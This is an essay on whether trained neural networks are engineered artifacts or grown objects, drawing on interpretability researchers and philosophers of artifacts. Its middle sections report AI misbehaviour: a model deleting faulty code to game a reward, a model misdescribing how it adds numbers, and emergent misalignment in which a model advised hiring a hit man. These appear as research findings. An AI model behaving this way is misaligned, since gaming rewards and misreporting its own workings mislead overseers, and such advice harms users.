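# Are Trained Neural Networks Engineered Artifacts or Grown Objects?

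## How neural networks are trained, and why people call them grown

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many simple arithmetic units. Neural networks translate text, recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers write the rules for most other software themselves, as when they type the rules of the tax code into a tax calculator. To make a neural network, they write a fairly short program that does the arithmetic and fill it with random numbers. They then run a procedure called training, which uses a large set of examples to correct those numbers bit by bit until the program does something useful.

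This way of making things has raised the question of what a trained network is. Philosophers usually define an artifact as an object that somebody intentionally makes, by modifying materials, for a purpose, and many of them hold that an artifact has its function because someone designed or selected it for that purpose. A hammer fits this definition easily, while a trained network fits it only in part. Companies make networks deliberately and for a use, but nobody designed the internal parts that produce a network's outputs, and many of the researchers who study those parts say that such systems are grown, not built. Whether they are right may affect what counts as a fault in a network and whether methods for understanding it should come from engineering or biology.

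### Weights, architecture, data and objective

The adjustable numbers in a network are called weights, or parameters. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a small extra step such as replacing a negative total with zero. A large weight gives one unit a strong influence on another, and a weight of zero gives it none. Will Douglas Heaven calculates in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) that a medium-sized language model, with 200 billion weights, would cover about 46 square miles if printed in 14-point type, roughly the area of San Francisco.

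After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one use to the next. Activations are the numbers that the units compute from a particular input and pass to one another.

The architecture specifies how many units the network has, how they form layers, which units feed into which, and what arithmetic each does. Most current language models use some version of an architecture called the transformer. The data are the examples used in training. For a language model, these are mostly text from web pages, books and computer code.

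Training pushes a quantity called the training objective up or down, and researchers call this quantity the loss when it measures error. In the podcast interview *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Josh Batson, who studies the insides of language models at Anthropic, explains that such a model turns words into lists of numbers, adds, multiplies and applies thresholds to them, and produces a score for how likely each word is to come next. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

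### One training step

Training repeats a single rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The rule lowers a weight if its gradient is positive, because raising it would increase the loss, and raises the weight if its gradient is negative. The developer picks a small number, called the learning rate, that sets the size of the step.

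A toy network with two weights estimates how many minutes a delivery van needs for a trip. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight, multiplies the number of traffic lights by the other, and adds the results. The weights start at 1 and 0.5. The training data contain a single trip of 2 kilometres with 1 traffic light, which took 5 minutes.

The network's estimate is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 minutes, which is 2.5 minutes too low. Let the loss be the square of the error, so 6.25. Calculus then gives the gradient for each weight as twice the error times the input that the weight multiplies. For the distance weight that makes 2 × (−2.5) × 2 = −10, and for the traffic-light weight 2 × (−2.5) × 1 = −5. With a learning rate of 0.05, the rule gives:

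- distance weight: 1 − 0.05 × (−10) = 1.5
- traffic-light weight: 0.5 − 0.05 × (−5) = 0.75

The new estimate is 3.75 minutes, and the loss has dropped to 1.56. Further steps move the estimate in the same direction, each by less than the last.

| Steps taken | Distance weight | Traffic-light weight | Estimate (minutes) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.56 |
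| 2 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 4.375 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.9375 | 4.6875 | 0.10 |

The weights approach 2 minutes per kilometre and 1 minute per traffic light. Nobody typed in those values, and they depend on where the weights began. Had the weights started at 0 and 3, the same rule on the same trip would have led to 0.8 and 3.4, which also give exactly 5 minutes. Both networks fit the training data, but for a trip of 5 kilometres with no traffic lights, one estimates 10 minutes and the other 4. Adding a second example to the data (1 kilometre, 3 lights, 5 minutes) would determine the weights, because only 2 and 1 fit both trips.

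A language model is trained the same way on a vastly larger scale. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in one backward pass through the layers. Each step averages over a random batch of examples, which is why the method's full name is stochastic gradient descent. The learning rule fits on one line, but nobody can follow the accumulated effect of an enormous number of steps on billions of weights at once. Heaven's article describes the algorithm itself as too complicated to follow, which seems to misplace the difficulty. The weights are also unlabeled. Each weight in the van example has a plain meaning because the developer chose distance and traffic lights as the inputs, whereas a weight deep inside a language model connects two units whose roles nobody assigned.

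### Pretraining and post-training

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text, and the loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. This phase uses most of the data and usually most of the computing power. The resulting network continues text plausibly, but it may follow a question with more questions, as if the first were the start of a quiz.

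Post-training starts from those weights and adjusts them further. Developers commonly begin with sample conversations in which an assistant answers as they would like, and train the model on these with the same next-word loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a second network trained on human judgments of which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training now aims to increase a reward rather than reduce an error, but it still changes the weights in small steps along a gradient, and developers do not install a trait such as politeness as a separate module.

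### What developers choose and what they do not

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. Developers also choose the objective, the learning rate, the size of the network and when to stop training. In post-training, they write the sample conversations, the instructions to human raters and the automatic checks. All of these are deliberate decisions that people at AI companies debate at length.

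Nobody chooses the value of any particular weight, what each unit will respond to, or how the network will get its answers. Batson gives an example in his interview with Frazier and colleagues. When a small Claude model adds two numbers, his team found, it uses at least three paths in parallel. One gets the last digit right, using something like a memorised addition table. Two others estimate the size of the sum, one closely and one very loosely. The results combine into the correct answer. When asked how it did the sum, however, the model describes carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. Batson's explanation is that next-word training rewards the right number after a phrase like "17 years later in", with no room for written working, so some way of adding in one step had to form. Training rewarded correct sums without specifying how the network should compute them.

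Developers influence many of a model's traits without setting them directly or leaving them to chance. They want the model to be courteous, decline certain requests and write working code. They cannot type these traits in, so they choose data and rewards to encourage them. Much of the disagreement about the word "grown" is about how reliably this indirect method produces the intended traits.

### Who says "grown", and in what words

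Amodei credits the phrase to his co-founder Chris Olah, one of the first people to attempt a systematic study of the parts inside neural networks. He writes that Olah is fond of saying that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built", with internal mechanisms that emerge without anyone directly designing them. Amodei compares this to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determines where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is hard to predict or to explain afterwards.

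Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the contrast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI will kill everybody if anyone makes it with present methods. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Their online *Resources for Chapter 2* grant that AIs are code running on computers, but hold that they are unlike traditional handcrafted software and break many assumptions that people make about human inventions. In a passage from the chapter quoted in Timothy B. Lee's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, they write that "engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it." They write that computers became powerful enough for gradient descent to produce AIs without any human needing to understand what grows inside.

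Batson and his colleague Emmanuel Ameisen are more tentative when they speak for themselves. Batson told Frazier and colleagues that AI models are "almost like biological systems" and that one could think of a model as "almost being grown" rather than engineered or designed. He compared a model to a horse that stops under its rider for no evident reason. Ameisen said in the O'Reilly podcast *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability* that nobody writes a language model the way people write a program, and that his team thinks of models as "almost grown".

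People tend to drop the "almost" when they repeat Batson's remark. In MIT Technology Review, Heaven paraphrases Batson as saying that large language models are not actually built but grown or evolved. The news site TechSpot picked up the remark from there. In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey writes that Batson holds the models are "effectively grown rather than built". Someone who read only the TechSpot version would take the remark as a settled classification, though Batson had offered it as a way of thinking.

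### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a network grown may be asserting any of the following:

1. Nobody wrote the weights.
2. Nobody understands how the weights produce what the network does.
3. Developers cannot set a single trait of the network at will.
4. Networks belong in the same class of things as organisms.
5. Researchers should study networks as they study organisms.

Olah, Amodei, Batson, Ameisen, Yudkowsky and Soares all assert that nobody wrote the weights, and their critics don't dispute it. It follows directly from the update rule. It is also true of much ordinary software, since a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into instructions for the chip, produces machine code that nobody typed. But an engineer can trace each stretch of that machine code to a line somebody wrote, and can usually find out why they wrote it. A weight in a language model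 traces back to a random starting value and a very long series of small corrections. The code, the data and the random start may completely determine the final weights, so that a careful rerun would reproduce them. That doesn't make anyone their author, since the developers can find out what the weights will be only by running the training.

Whether anyone understands the weights is a separate question from whether anyone wrote them, although speakers often conflate the two. Nobody typed the 2 and the 1 in the van example, yet anyone can see what they do, and banks run old programs that people wrote line by line but no current employee understands. Amodei is careful to say that when a model summarises a financial document, we have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it picks certain words or why it sometimes errs. He calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the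 history of technology. In the same essay he reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model, but guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more. The ignorance he describes is therefore partial and shrinking. Asked what he would tell software developers, Ameisen says first that models can be understood and are worth the effort. Dan Mossing, a research scientist at OpenAI, is more pessimistic and says in MIT Technology Review that no human brain can ever fully grasp such a system. That is a high standard, which few people could meet for an airliner.

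Lee, in Understanding AI, accepts that nobody fully understands grown systems, and he uses the point against Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that humans cannot foresee what training will produce, just as a clever observer could not have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of natural selection. They also expect a superintelligent AI to master the workings of DNA within about a week and then design living things at will. Lee finds these beliefs hard to reconcile, because if some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, then organisms are surely among them, and a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments too.

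The best answer to Lee is that predicting where a process of growth will end up is a different task from working out how the finished product operates. A biologist who could never have predicted the peacock's tail can still dissect one. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore say both that evolution is unpredictable and that a sufficiently able mind could read a genome. But this answer weakens their own argument, because it means that the unpredictability of training does not by itself show that people will be unable to check what training has produced.

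The sharpest dispute is over the claim that developers cannot set single traits at will. "You don't get what you train for," Yudkowsky and Soares write. They hold that, whatever the training, a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly out of line with human ones. Ameisen makes a more modest version of the claim. Someone who finds a wrongly set variable in an ordinary program can correct it. But even if his team could show exactly how a model goes wrong, he says, they would repair it by retraining it on different examples, as if one could help a child only by changing the school curriculum.

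Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the comparison with evolution that the strong version relies on. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life, so evolution controls behaviour only coarsely. Gradient descent has "granular control over all parameters in a neural network". They think it is much more like a person learning than a species evolving, and that the effects of upbringing are fairly predictable. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will most likely come to think so too. "You do get what you train for," they conclude. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version.

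They are right that the control differs in how fine it is, and this weakens the evolutionary analogy. (In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier complains more generally of examples that don't quite make sense and premises left half explained.) But fine control by the algorithm is different from fine control by the developer. The update rule adjusted both weights of the van network precisely, yet it arrived at 2 and 1 from one start and at 0.8 and 3.4 from another. The two resulting networks give indistinguishable outputs on the training data but very different ones for a long road without traffic lights. More data narrow the range of possible outcomes, and developers of language models have a great deal of data, but they have to test the models to find out whether it is enough to determine behaviour in situations unlike any in training.

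Evidence also suggests that training a model on one trait can change others. Heaven reports in MIT Technology Review that researchers trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security holes. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and one recommended hiring a hit man to kill a spouse. Mossing and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results by training models to give bad advice about law or cars. When they compared the networks before and after training, they identified ten internal parts that appeared to represent toxic or sarcastic personas, and found that the narrow training had strengthened all ten. Although Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that the researchers were training for bad behaviour and got it, the bad behaviour went well beyond what the researchers had trained for and appeared in areas they had not targeted.

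Part of the disagreement is over the phrase "what you train for", which can mean what the objective rewards or what the developers intended when they wrote it. OpenAI's researchers found that a model meant to fix faulty code sometimes deleted it instead, which also removed the bug. They got what they trained for in the first sense, since the reward didn't distinguish repairs from deletions, but not in the second. They then changed the training set-up to make this kind of cheating harder, which is the sort of correction Barnett and colleagues have in mind. The evidence seems to support a position between the two slogans, that developers can push broad traits in a chosen direction, and often succeed, but can't change one trait and rely on the others staying the same.

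Changing a model means retraining it, with one partial exception. Anthropic's researchers amplified a single feature inside a finished network, the one that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge. But Amodei reports that it did so even in conversations on unrelated subjects, so this method hardly let the researchers set a trait at will either.

None of these speakers says that networks are literally organisms. Batson comes closest, with the phrase "almost like biological systems". Amodei compares networks to plants, but his list of other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail includes economies and snowflakes as well as human evolution and brain development. Snowflakes grow without being alive. An organism feeds, repairs itself and reproduces, while a file of weights does none of these things and sits unchanged on a disk until somebody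 runs it. The distinction between growing and making is also not always sharp, since farmers both grow crops and breed them for a purpose.

Biological vocabulary can also lead people to assume conclusions they haven't tested. IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026) describes a satire by that researcher, Adrian de Wynter. He found that 57% of the hundreds of papers he had reviewed in two years assumed human-like traits in language models before running any experiment. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that they exist. In response, he built logic gates from goats in the computer game *Age of Empires II* and described the goats in the same vocabulary, as agents that cooperate and pass on information. He was criticizing talk of human-like minds, which goes further than talk of growth, but the danger is similar. A defender of the analogy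 can answer that it was meant to describe the position of someone studying a network, not the network itself. That person has a complete working system but no design document that explains its parts.

That answer leads to a proposal about method, that researchers should study networks as they study organisms. Ameisen and Batson both make it, at least for their own work. In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen describes looking for the parts of a model that light up in different contexts, then turning a part off to see whether the model stops doing what he thinks the part does. He says hardly anyone would analyse a program this way, but a biologist would study a mouse this way. Batson calls the tracing of activations "very much a biological type of analysis", unlike mathematics or physics. Researchers who favour biology still differ over which branch to follow. Many follow neuroscience, while Naomi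 Saphra, whom Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* profiles, prefers evolutionary biology because, she argues, nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent".

The other four claims support the proposal less than one might expect. Someone could accept that nobody wrote the weights and still think the best way to study them is to test them as engineers test a bridge, or to derive what training must produce from the mathematics of the update rule. Working conditions also differ, since a neuroscientist records from a small fraction of an animal's neurons, while a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and activation and rerun the same input as often as needed. Later in the same interview, Ameisen also accepts an engineering comparison, agreeing that his team's tools could become something like a debugger, which programmers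 use to pause a running program and inspect its variables. He thinks the mouse and debugger comparisons are both apt. How well each one guides research depends largely on what researchers have found by following it.

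## Whether a trained network meets the definition of an artifact

Nobody wrote the weights of a trained network. Whether the network is still an artifact depends on how much of an object its maker must intend, which philosophers disagree about.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, philosophers often assume, without stating it, a standard definition on which an artifact must be made intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. The intention condition excludes the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor, along with natural objects such as salamanders and stars. The modification condition excludes a stick that someone picks up to throw for a dog. The purpose condition excludes the scraps left when someone tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason. An artifact need not be a solid object. The entry lists software, languages and musical performances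 among the candidates, so a network doesn't fail the definition merely because it is a file of numbers.

The definition goes back to Aristotle, who divided things into those that exist by nature and those that exist by craft. A plant or an animal has its origin in itself, while a bed or a coat has its origin in its maker, and more exactly in the form the maker has in mind. A trained network fits neither description well. A program that people wrote and started changes its weights from outside, much as a carpenter changes wood. But nobody had the finished weights in mind beforehand, and in that respect they are more like a plant, whose form the gardener doesn't need to know. Aristotle's examples give no reason to separate the source of the change from the source of the form, because both lie with the carpenter in the case of a bed and in the acorn in the case of an oak.

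### How much the maker has to intend

The philosopher Risto Hilpinen sets a fairly undemanding requirement for artifacts, which he calls the Dependence Condition. *Artifact* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1999) explains that an artifact's existence and some, but not necessarily all, of its properties must depend on an author's intention to make an object of a certain kind. Hilpinen distinguishes an object's intended character, the descriptions its author wants it to satisfy, from its actual character, all the properties it has. The actual character is always much richer. For example, a carpenter who sets out to make an oak chair with four legs doesn't choose the pattern of the grain. The work succeeds if the actual character includes the intended one, whatever else it includes.

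Amie Thomasson requires more of the maker. As the philosopher Tim Juvshik reports her view in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (2021), makers must have a substantive and largely correct concept of the kind of thing they are making, and must succeed, at least to some degree, in giving the object the features that the concept includes. Juvshik uses an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which someone pushes dirt into a little pile while intending to make a chair. This person hasn't made a chair, partly because they don't seem to know what a chair is. How closely the product has to match the concept varies. A cake can stray a long way from the recipe and still be a cake, but a transistor radio can't stray far. Thomasson also holds that makers have a certain privileged knowledge of what they make, as when a carpenter knows what a chair is for without running experiments on it.

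Juvshik himself defends a simpler condition, that something is an artifact of a given kind only if somebody successfully carried out an intention to make a thing of that kind. An intention somewhere in the object's history isn't enough. Someone who deliberately plants an acorn helps cause an oak tree, but their intention isn't part of what makes the tree an oak.

Juvshik answers several apparent counterexamples to this condition by locating the intention in a later decision to use the object. In one, a woman called Sophie accidentally knocks wood and glue off a table, and the pieces happen to stick together in the shape of a chair, which she carries indoors and sits on. Juvshik says that Sophie made a chair when she decided to use the object as one, not when the glue set. He calls this appropriation and treats Post-it notes the same way. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong industrial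 adhesive and produced a weak one. On Juvshik's account, Post-it adhesive came into existence about ten years later, when Art Fry decided to put Silver's product on the back of paper.

Factories raise a different difficulty, because an automated plant makes frozen yogurt without anyone attending to any particular tub. Juvshik replies that the plant's designers intended to make frozen yogurt indirectly, by building machinery that would foreseeably produce it. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith imagines a character named Harry who makes carabiners (the metal clips that climbers use) all day without knowing what they are for. Juvshik similarly says that the intention that matters in this case is the designer's.

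Appropriation makes Juvshik's condition rather easy to satisfy, because almost any useful object that lacks a maker's intention can acquire a user's intention later. But the user has to do something with the object as well as think about it, and has to intend the change to last, so a coffee mug that holds down papers for an afternoon doesn't become a paperweight. Often other people must accept the new use too. Juvshik's later paper *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* loosens the condition further by allowing some artifacts to depend on a group's acceptance even though their maker's intention failed.

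### The system, the weights and the parts inside

People use "network" to mean a company's public product, the file of weights it runs on, or sometimes the mechanisms researchers find in those weights. Whether a network meets the definition of an artifact depends on which of these is meant.

A deployed system such as a chatbot consists of the weights, the program that runs them, the instructions that the company adds to each conversation, any filters, and the screen where people type. It satisfies every condition above, because a company set out to make a chatbot, knew roughly what a chatbot is, and made one for people to use. Its purpose is unusually broad, since people ask it for both recipes and computer code, but Hilpinen's account allows an object to serve many purposes at once. The required match is also loose, closer to the cake than to the radio, so getting some facts wrong makes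 a system a worse chatbot without disqualifying it as one.

The file of weights also qualifies, though less obviously. Developers start a training run to obtain this file, and they want it so that the system will work. Training modifies the material about as thoroughly as possible, because the initial numbers do nothing useful. The developers' intention is indirect in Juvshik's sense, like that of the people who built the yogurt plant. But yogurt engineers can describe the finished product in detail before the plant opens. A network's developers can specify the number of weights, how the file will store them, and how small an error they hope for, but they can't say what the weights will be.

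That ignorance doesn't violate the Dependence Condition, which covers only some of the properties. Whether it violates Thomasson's demand depends on what she would count as giving an object its features. Developers have a correct concept of the weights, but it covers only what the weights must do. They set a test and let the training program search for numbers that pass it. In the delivery van example, two different pairs of weights passed the test on the single trip, and the developer's intention favoured neither. It seems reasonable to say that the developers made the weights but gave them only a few of their features.

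Hilpinen holds that authorship comes in degrees. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites St. Bonaventure, who in the 13th century distinguished four ways of making a book. A scribe copies other people's words, a compiler combines them without adding any, a commentator adds explanations, and an author writes mainly his own material and uses other people's words to support it. A developer who gathers an enormous amount of text and trains a network on it resembles the compiler more than the author. But unlike a compiler, who can say whose words are on any page, a developer usually can't say which text a given weight came from.

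Juvshik discusses a similar case in a footnote, where he imagines a program that teaches itself to make frozen yogurt but is less sophisticated than an AI that would count as a person. He writes that whether such a program has intentions depends on one's theory of mind, and he offers two possible answers that don't require it to have any. The product might not be frozen yogurt until somebody decides to treat it as such, or the programmer might resemble an inventor who works by trial and error and relies on a chancy process. The second answer is clearly better for a file of weights, because developers choose the objective beforehand and throw away or retrain results that score badly, whereas Fry came across the adhesive and then thought of a use for it.

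The definition does not fit a trained network's internal parts. For example, one of the paths that Anthropic's small Claude model uses for addition gives only a very loose estimate of the sum. Nobody at Anthropic intended to make a loose estimator of sums, and apparently nobody had a concept of such a part in this model until researchers came across it, so it fails both Thomasson's condition and Juvshik's. Unlike the maker of a car's fuel pump, the developers also had no privileged knowledge of the part and had to investigate their own product as an outsider would.

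Training modified the weights that make up the network, so the network meets the material condition. It is harder to say whether the network has a purpose. If purposes come only from makers, it has none of its own, but *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton, 2020) rejects the common view that an artifact's function depends on what its maker intended.

| Condition | Deployed system | File of weights | Internal parts |
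|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody made it intentionally | Yes | Yes, by running a training program | Not as the particular parts they are |
| Making it modified some material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has a purpose | Yes | Yes, to run the system | Disputed |
| Existence and some properties depend on an author's intention (Hilpinen) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the same is true of sawdust |
| Maker had a largely correct concept of it (Thomasson) | Yes | Of what the weights do, not of their values | No |
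| Somebody intended to make that kind of thing (Juvshik) | Yes | Yes, indirectly | No, unless someone later puts the part to lasting use |

Developers choose some parts of a network, such as the layers and the connections between them, so those parts don't belong in the last column. The distance weight in the van network was also close to a designed part, because the developer decided that it would multiply a distance and left only its size to training. The estimator in Claude is far from a designed part, because nobody chose its size, its place in the network or its function.

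### Sawdust or indirect intention

If nobody intended the estimator, it might be what Hilpinen calls residue, which is anything a maker modifies or produces without intending to, such as sawdust or the scraps of cloth on a tailor's floor. The Dependence Condition can't separate residue from artifacts, because it holds for both. The estimator wouldn't exist if nobody had intended to make a language model, just as sawdust wouldn't exist if nobody had intended to make a table.

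But sawdust is a poor comparison, because a carpenter can sweep it away without harming the table, whereas disabling the paths that do the adding should damage the model's arithmetic. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a different test, which the biologist James Gould devised for things that animals make. Some wasps build round mud pots and stock them with paralysed insects for their young. Few people would credit a wasp with intentions, so Gould counts a product as an animal artifact if it is useful to the animal or its offspring, and as residue if it isn't. Under a similar rule for networks, based on whether a part is useful to the developers, the estimator would count as an artifact. But this rule drops the requirement of intention, which is the condition at issue, and a wasp's pot is an artifact only in a looser sense.

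A defender of the intention condition can reply that the developers intended the estimator indirectly. They wanted a model that predicts text well, and because text contains sums, they wanted it to contain something that gets sums right. The estimator is part of what does this. This reply is partly right, but it depends on how one describes the estimator. The developers may well have intended the network to contain some means of adding, but it doesn't follow that they intended these particular paths. Similarly, a newspaper editor who orders a crossword intends it to have clues without intending any particular one. But somebody else writes those clues and intends each of them, whereas gradient descent is a rule of arithmetic with no intentions, so nobody else intended the estimator. Juvshik's wording also counts against stretching the idea of intention this far. He says that the designers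 of the yogurt plant both foresee and intend the yogurt, but nobody foresaw two rough estimates running alongside an exact last digit.

The reply is even weaker for parts that developers don't want. The ten persona-like parts that OpenAI's researchers found are unintended products of intentional work and have no use to anyone, which makes them the closest thing in a network to residue. They matter more than sawdust, though, because they remain in the product and affect how it behaves.

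An unplanned ability is a different case because it belongs to the whole system and people can use it. The philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes, whom Juvshik discusses, distinguishes accidental making, in which someone fails to make one thing and thereby makes another, from incidental making, in which someone succeeds in making one thing and makes another in the process. Lopes's example of incidental making is black powder, which the Chinese made for fireworks and which was also gunpowder. A company that trains a model to continue text and finds that it can translate would be a similar case. Juvshik rejects this analysis. In his view, black powder became gunpowder only when people developed guns and decided to use it in them. Likewise, a model would become a translation tool only when somebody began using it as one.

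Juvshik's account seems the better of the two for abilities, since it explains why a company can discover what its product is good for and then sell it for that. It works less well for internal parts, because most people who benefit from the estimator have never heard of it and so can't appropriate it. Acceptance by a group doesn't help much either. *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* describes a metal figure-eight designed by manufacturers for climbers to lower themselves on a rope. Many climbers also use it to protect a partner, and according to the philosopher Marcel Scheele, it became a device for both because the climbing community treats it as one. Researchers who agree that part of a network estimates sums, however, are accepting a description of it, not adopting a use for it.

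When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they used an internal part of the model as a control, much as someone might use a mug as a paperweight. If a company routinely relied on such a feature to steer its model, the feature would become an artifact on Juvshik's account, even if training had produced it years earlier.

### Seedless grapes and the continuum

Farmers and breeders have long deliberately shaped things that grow. Dan Sperber (2007) argues in *Seedless Grapes* that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time, and that this should make us reconsider the notion of an artifact.

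Sperber's example, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, is the seedless grape, a fruit that looks entirely artificial. He thinks it has kept its biological function of helping the vine reproduce, even though it seems to have only the cultural function of pleasing people. An ordinary grape attracts an animal, which eats it and scatters the seeds, while a seedless grape attracts people, who eat it and then plant more of the vine from cuttings. The seedless grape carries out its biological function by carrying out its cultural one, and the reverse is also true, so there is no clear boundary between the natural and the cultural.

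The other two conditions, intention and modification, are also matters of degree. People who keep walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, and someone else may walk the same route in order to make an identical path. The standard definition makes only the second path an artifact, but it is hard to say what this distinction is useful for, or whether the first path would become an artifact once its owner noticed it and began to sweep away the leaves. It is also unclear how much modification is enough. A person who brings home a shell to use as a paperweight has moved it, and might also wash or polish it. A stone used as a hammer loses fragments from the first blow and eventually becomes round. Sperber concludes that nobody can usefully define "artifact" as a theoretical term, and that the social sciences can do without it.

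Many philosophers have answered by adding categories. Hilpinen puts residue and naturefacts between natural objects and artifacts. A naturefact, a category he takes from the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, is a natural object that someone uses for a purpose without modifying it. Randall Dipert calls such objects instruments. He reserves "tool" for an instrument that somebody has modified on purpose, and "artifact" for a tool whose maker also intends people to recognise it as a tool, such as a claw hammer of the usual shape. Muhammad Khalidi defends more generally the practice of classifying things with blurred boundaries. He points out that widely accepted kinds in chemistry and biology also have graded membership, and argues that a kind can be real even if human interests partly determine where scientists draw its limits, provided that facts about the world also constrain those limits.

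Khalidi's reply seems to answer the objection that a term with vague boundaries is useless, but it doesn't address another objection. According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers mostly devise these schemes to save the old contrast between artifacts and natural objects, without explaining what anyone needs it for.

Trained networks suggest that the distinction between artifacts and other objects can help a person decide how to find out what a thing is for. If the thing, or a part of it, depends closely on somebody's intention, the person can ask whoever had that intention or read the plans. Otherwise, the person has to study the thing itself. Thomasson's claim about privileged knowledge implies this difference, which matters in practice to anybody trying to predict what a network will do. The distinction can be applied in degrees, and it can give one answer for a chatbot and another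 for the estimator inside it.

Networks also expose a gap in the graded scales of Hilpinen and Dipert, which run from natural objects, through objects that people find and use, to objects that people design. A chatbot is an artifact even by Dipert's strict standard, since its makers want people to recognise it as something to type questions into. The estimator does not fit well anywhere on either scale. It isn't a natural object that somebody found, because it exists only inside a manufactured product, and it is too useful to be residue. Sperber could fairly take this as further evidence for his view. But a seedless grape is a borderline case as a whole, whereas most of the difficulty with a network disappears once we specify whether we mean the product, the weights or a part.

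### Wheat, horses and networks

Ruby (2026) presented the comparison with domesticated organisms to a general audience in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in December. Ruby defines a technological artifact as something that humans have designed or shaped to suit their desires and needs. This definition includes dogs and irrigation canals but excludes wolves and natural rivers. Some technologies, such as cars, are "built". People make parts from metal and plastic and assemble them, and an engineer who designed the car could explain the reason for every part, given enough time. Ruby writes that AI belongs with wheat and horses, though people tend to class it with cars and dishwashers.

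The definition is broader than the philosophers' one, since people can shape a thing to their needs without intending to make that kind of thing. Early farmers probably changed wheat considerably without planning to, by sowing grain from whichever plants they had managed to harvest. Ruby's picture of built technology is also a little idealised. Juvshik notes that a very tall skyscraper or the Large Hadron Collider is too complicated for one person to design, so its engineers can explain every part only as a group. But each part has, or had, someone who could explain it, whereas the estimator in Claude had no one. In this respect wheat is a better comparison than a car, because breeders can successfully choose which plants to cross and which offspring to keep without knowing how the plant makes its grain.

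Networks differ considerably from crops in other respects. Domestication starts from something that already works. Wolves could hunt and wild horses could run before anyone tamed them, and people altered these animals only somewhat. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so it has no abilities to modify. In *Artefacts and Living Artefacts*, Siipi (2003) argues that a living or non-living thing is an artifact only if bringing it into existence is closely related to modifying it intentionally. By that criterion, a network is a more straightforward artifact than a tamed horse, because the process that modifies its weights also brings the finished network into existence.

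A grain of wheat also contains the source of its own growth. Given soil, water and warmth, its cells divide and specialise without further instruction. A file of weights cannot develop in this way. The training program calculates and applies every correction, and if somebody stops the program, the weights stay as they are. The network does contribute to its own training, since each correction depends on the errors it has just made, and in reinforcement learning the model even produces the answers that training then scores. But this kind of dependence is not usually considered growth, since a machine that measures a lens and polishes wherever the glass is still too thick also works from the current state of the lens.

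Unlike wheat, which produces varied seeds that breeders can select from, a network doesn't reproduce. People copy it or train another one, sometimes starting from the old weights. In this respect it resembles Sperber's seedless vine, which depends on people to take cuttings, and they do so because they like the fruit. Companies likewise keep and copy the networks that customers like. But people also make more copies of popular corkscrews, and a cutting, unlike a copied network, still has to root and grow by itself.

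Horses also have interests of their own. A horse can be thirsty or in pain whatever its owner wants from it, and what is good for racing may be bad for the horse. Even wheat can do well or badly by a standard that doesn't depend on the farmer's plans. When a network's loss falls, by contrast, the network has improved by a standard its developers chose. Some people think that advanced AI systems have interests or will come to have them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have preferences that conflict with ours. Whether they are right depends on how such systems behave and what, if anything, they experience. Calling networks a technology like horses provides no evidence on this, and may lead readers to assume that networks do have interests.

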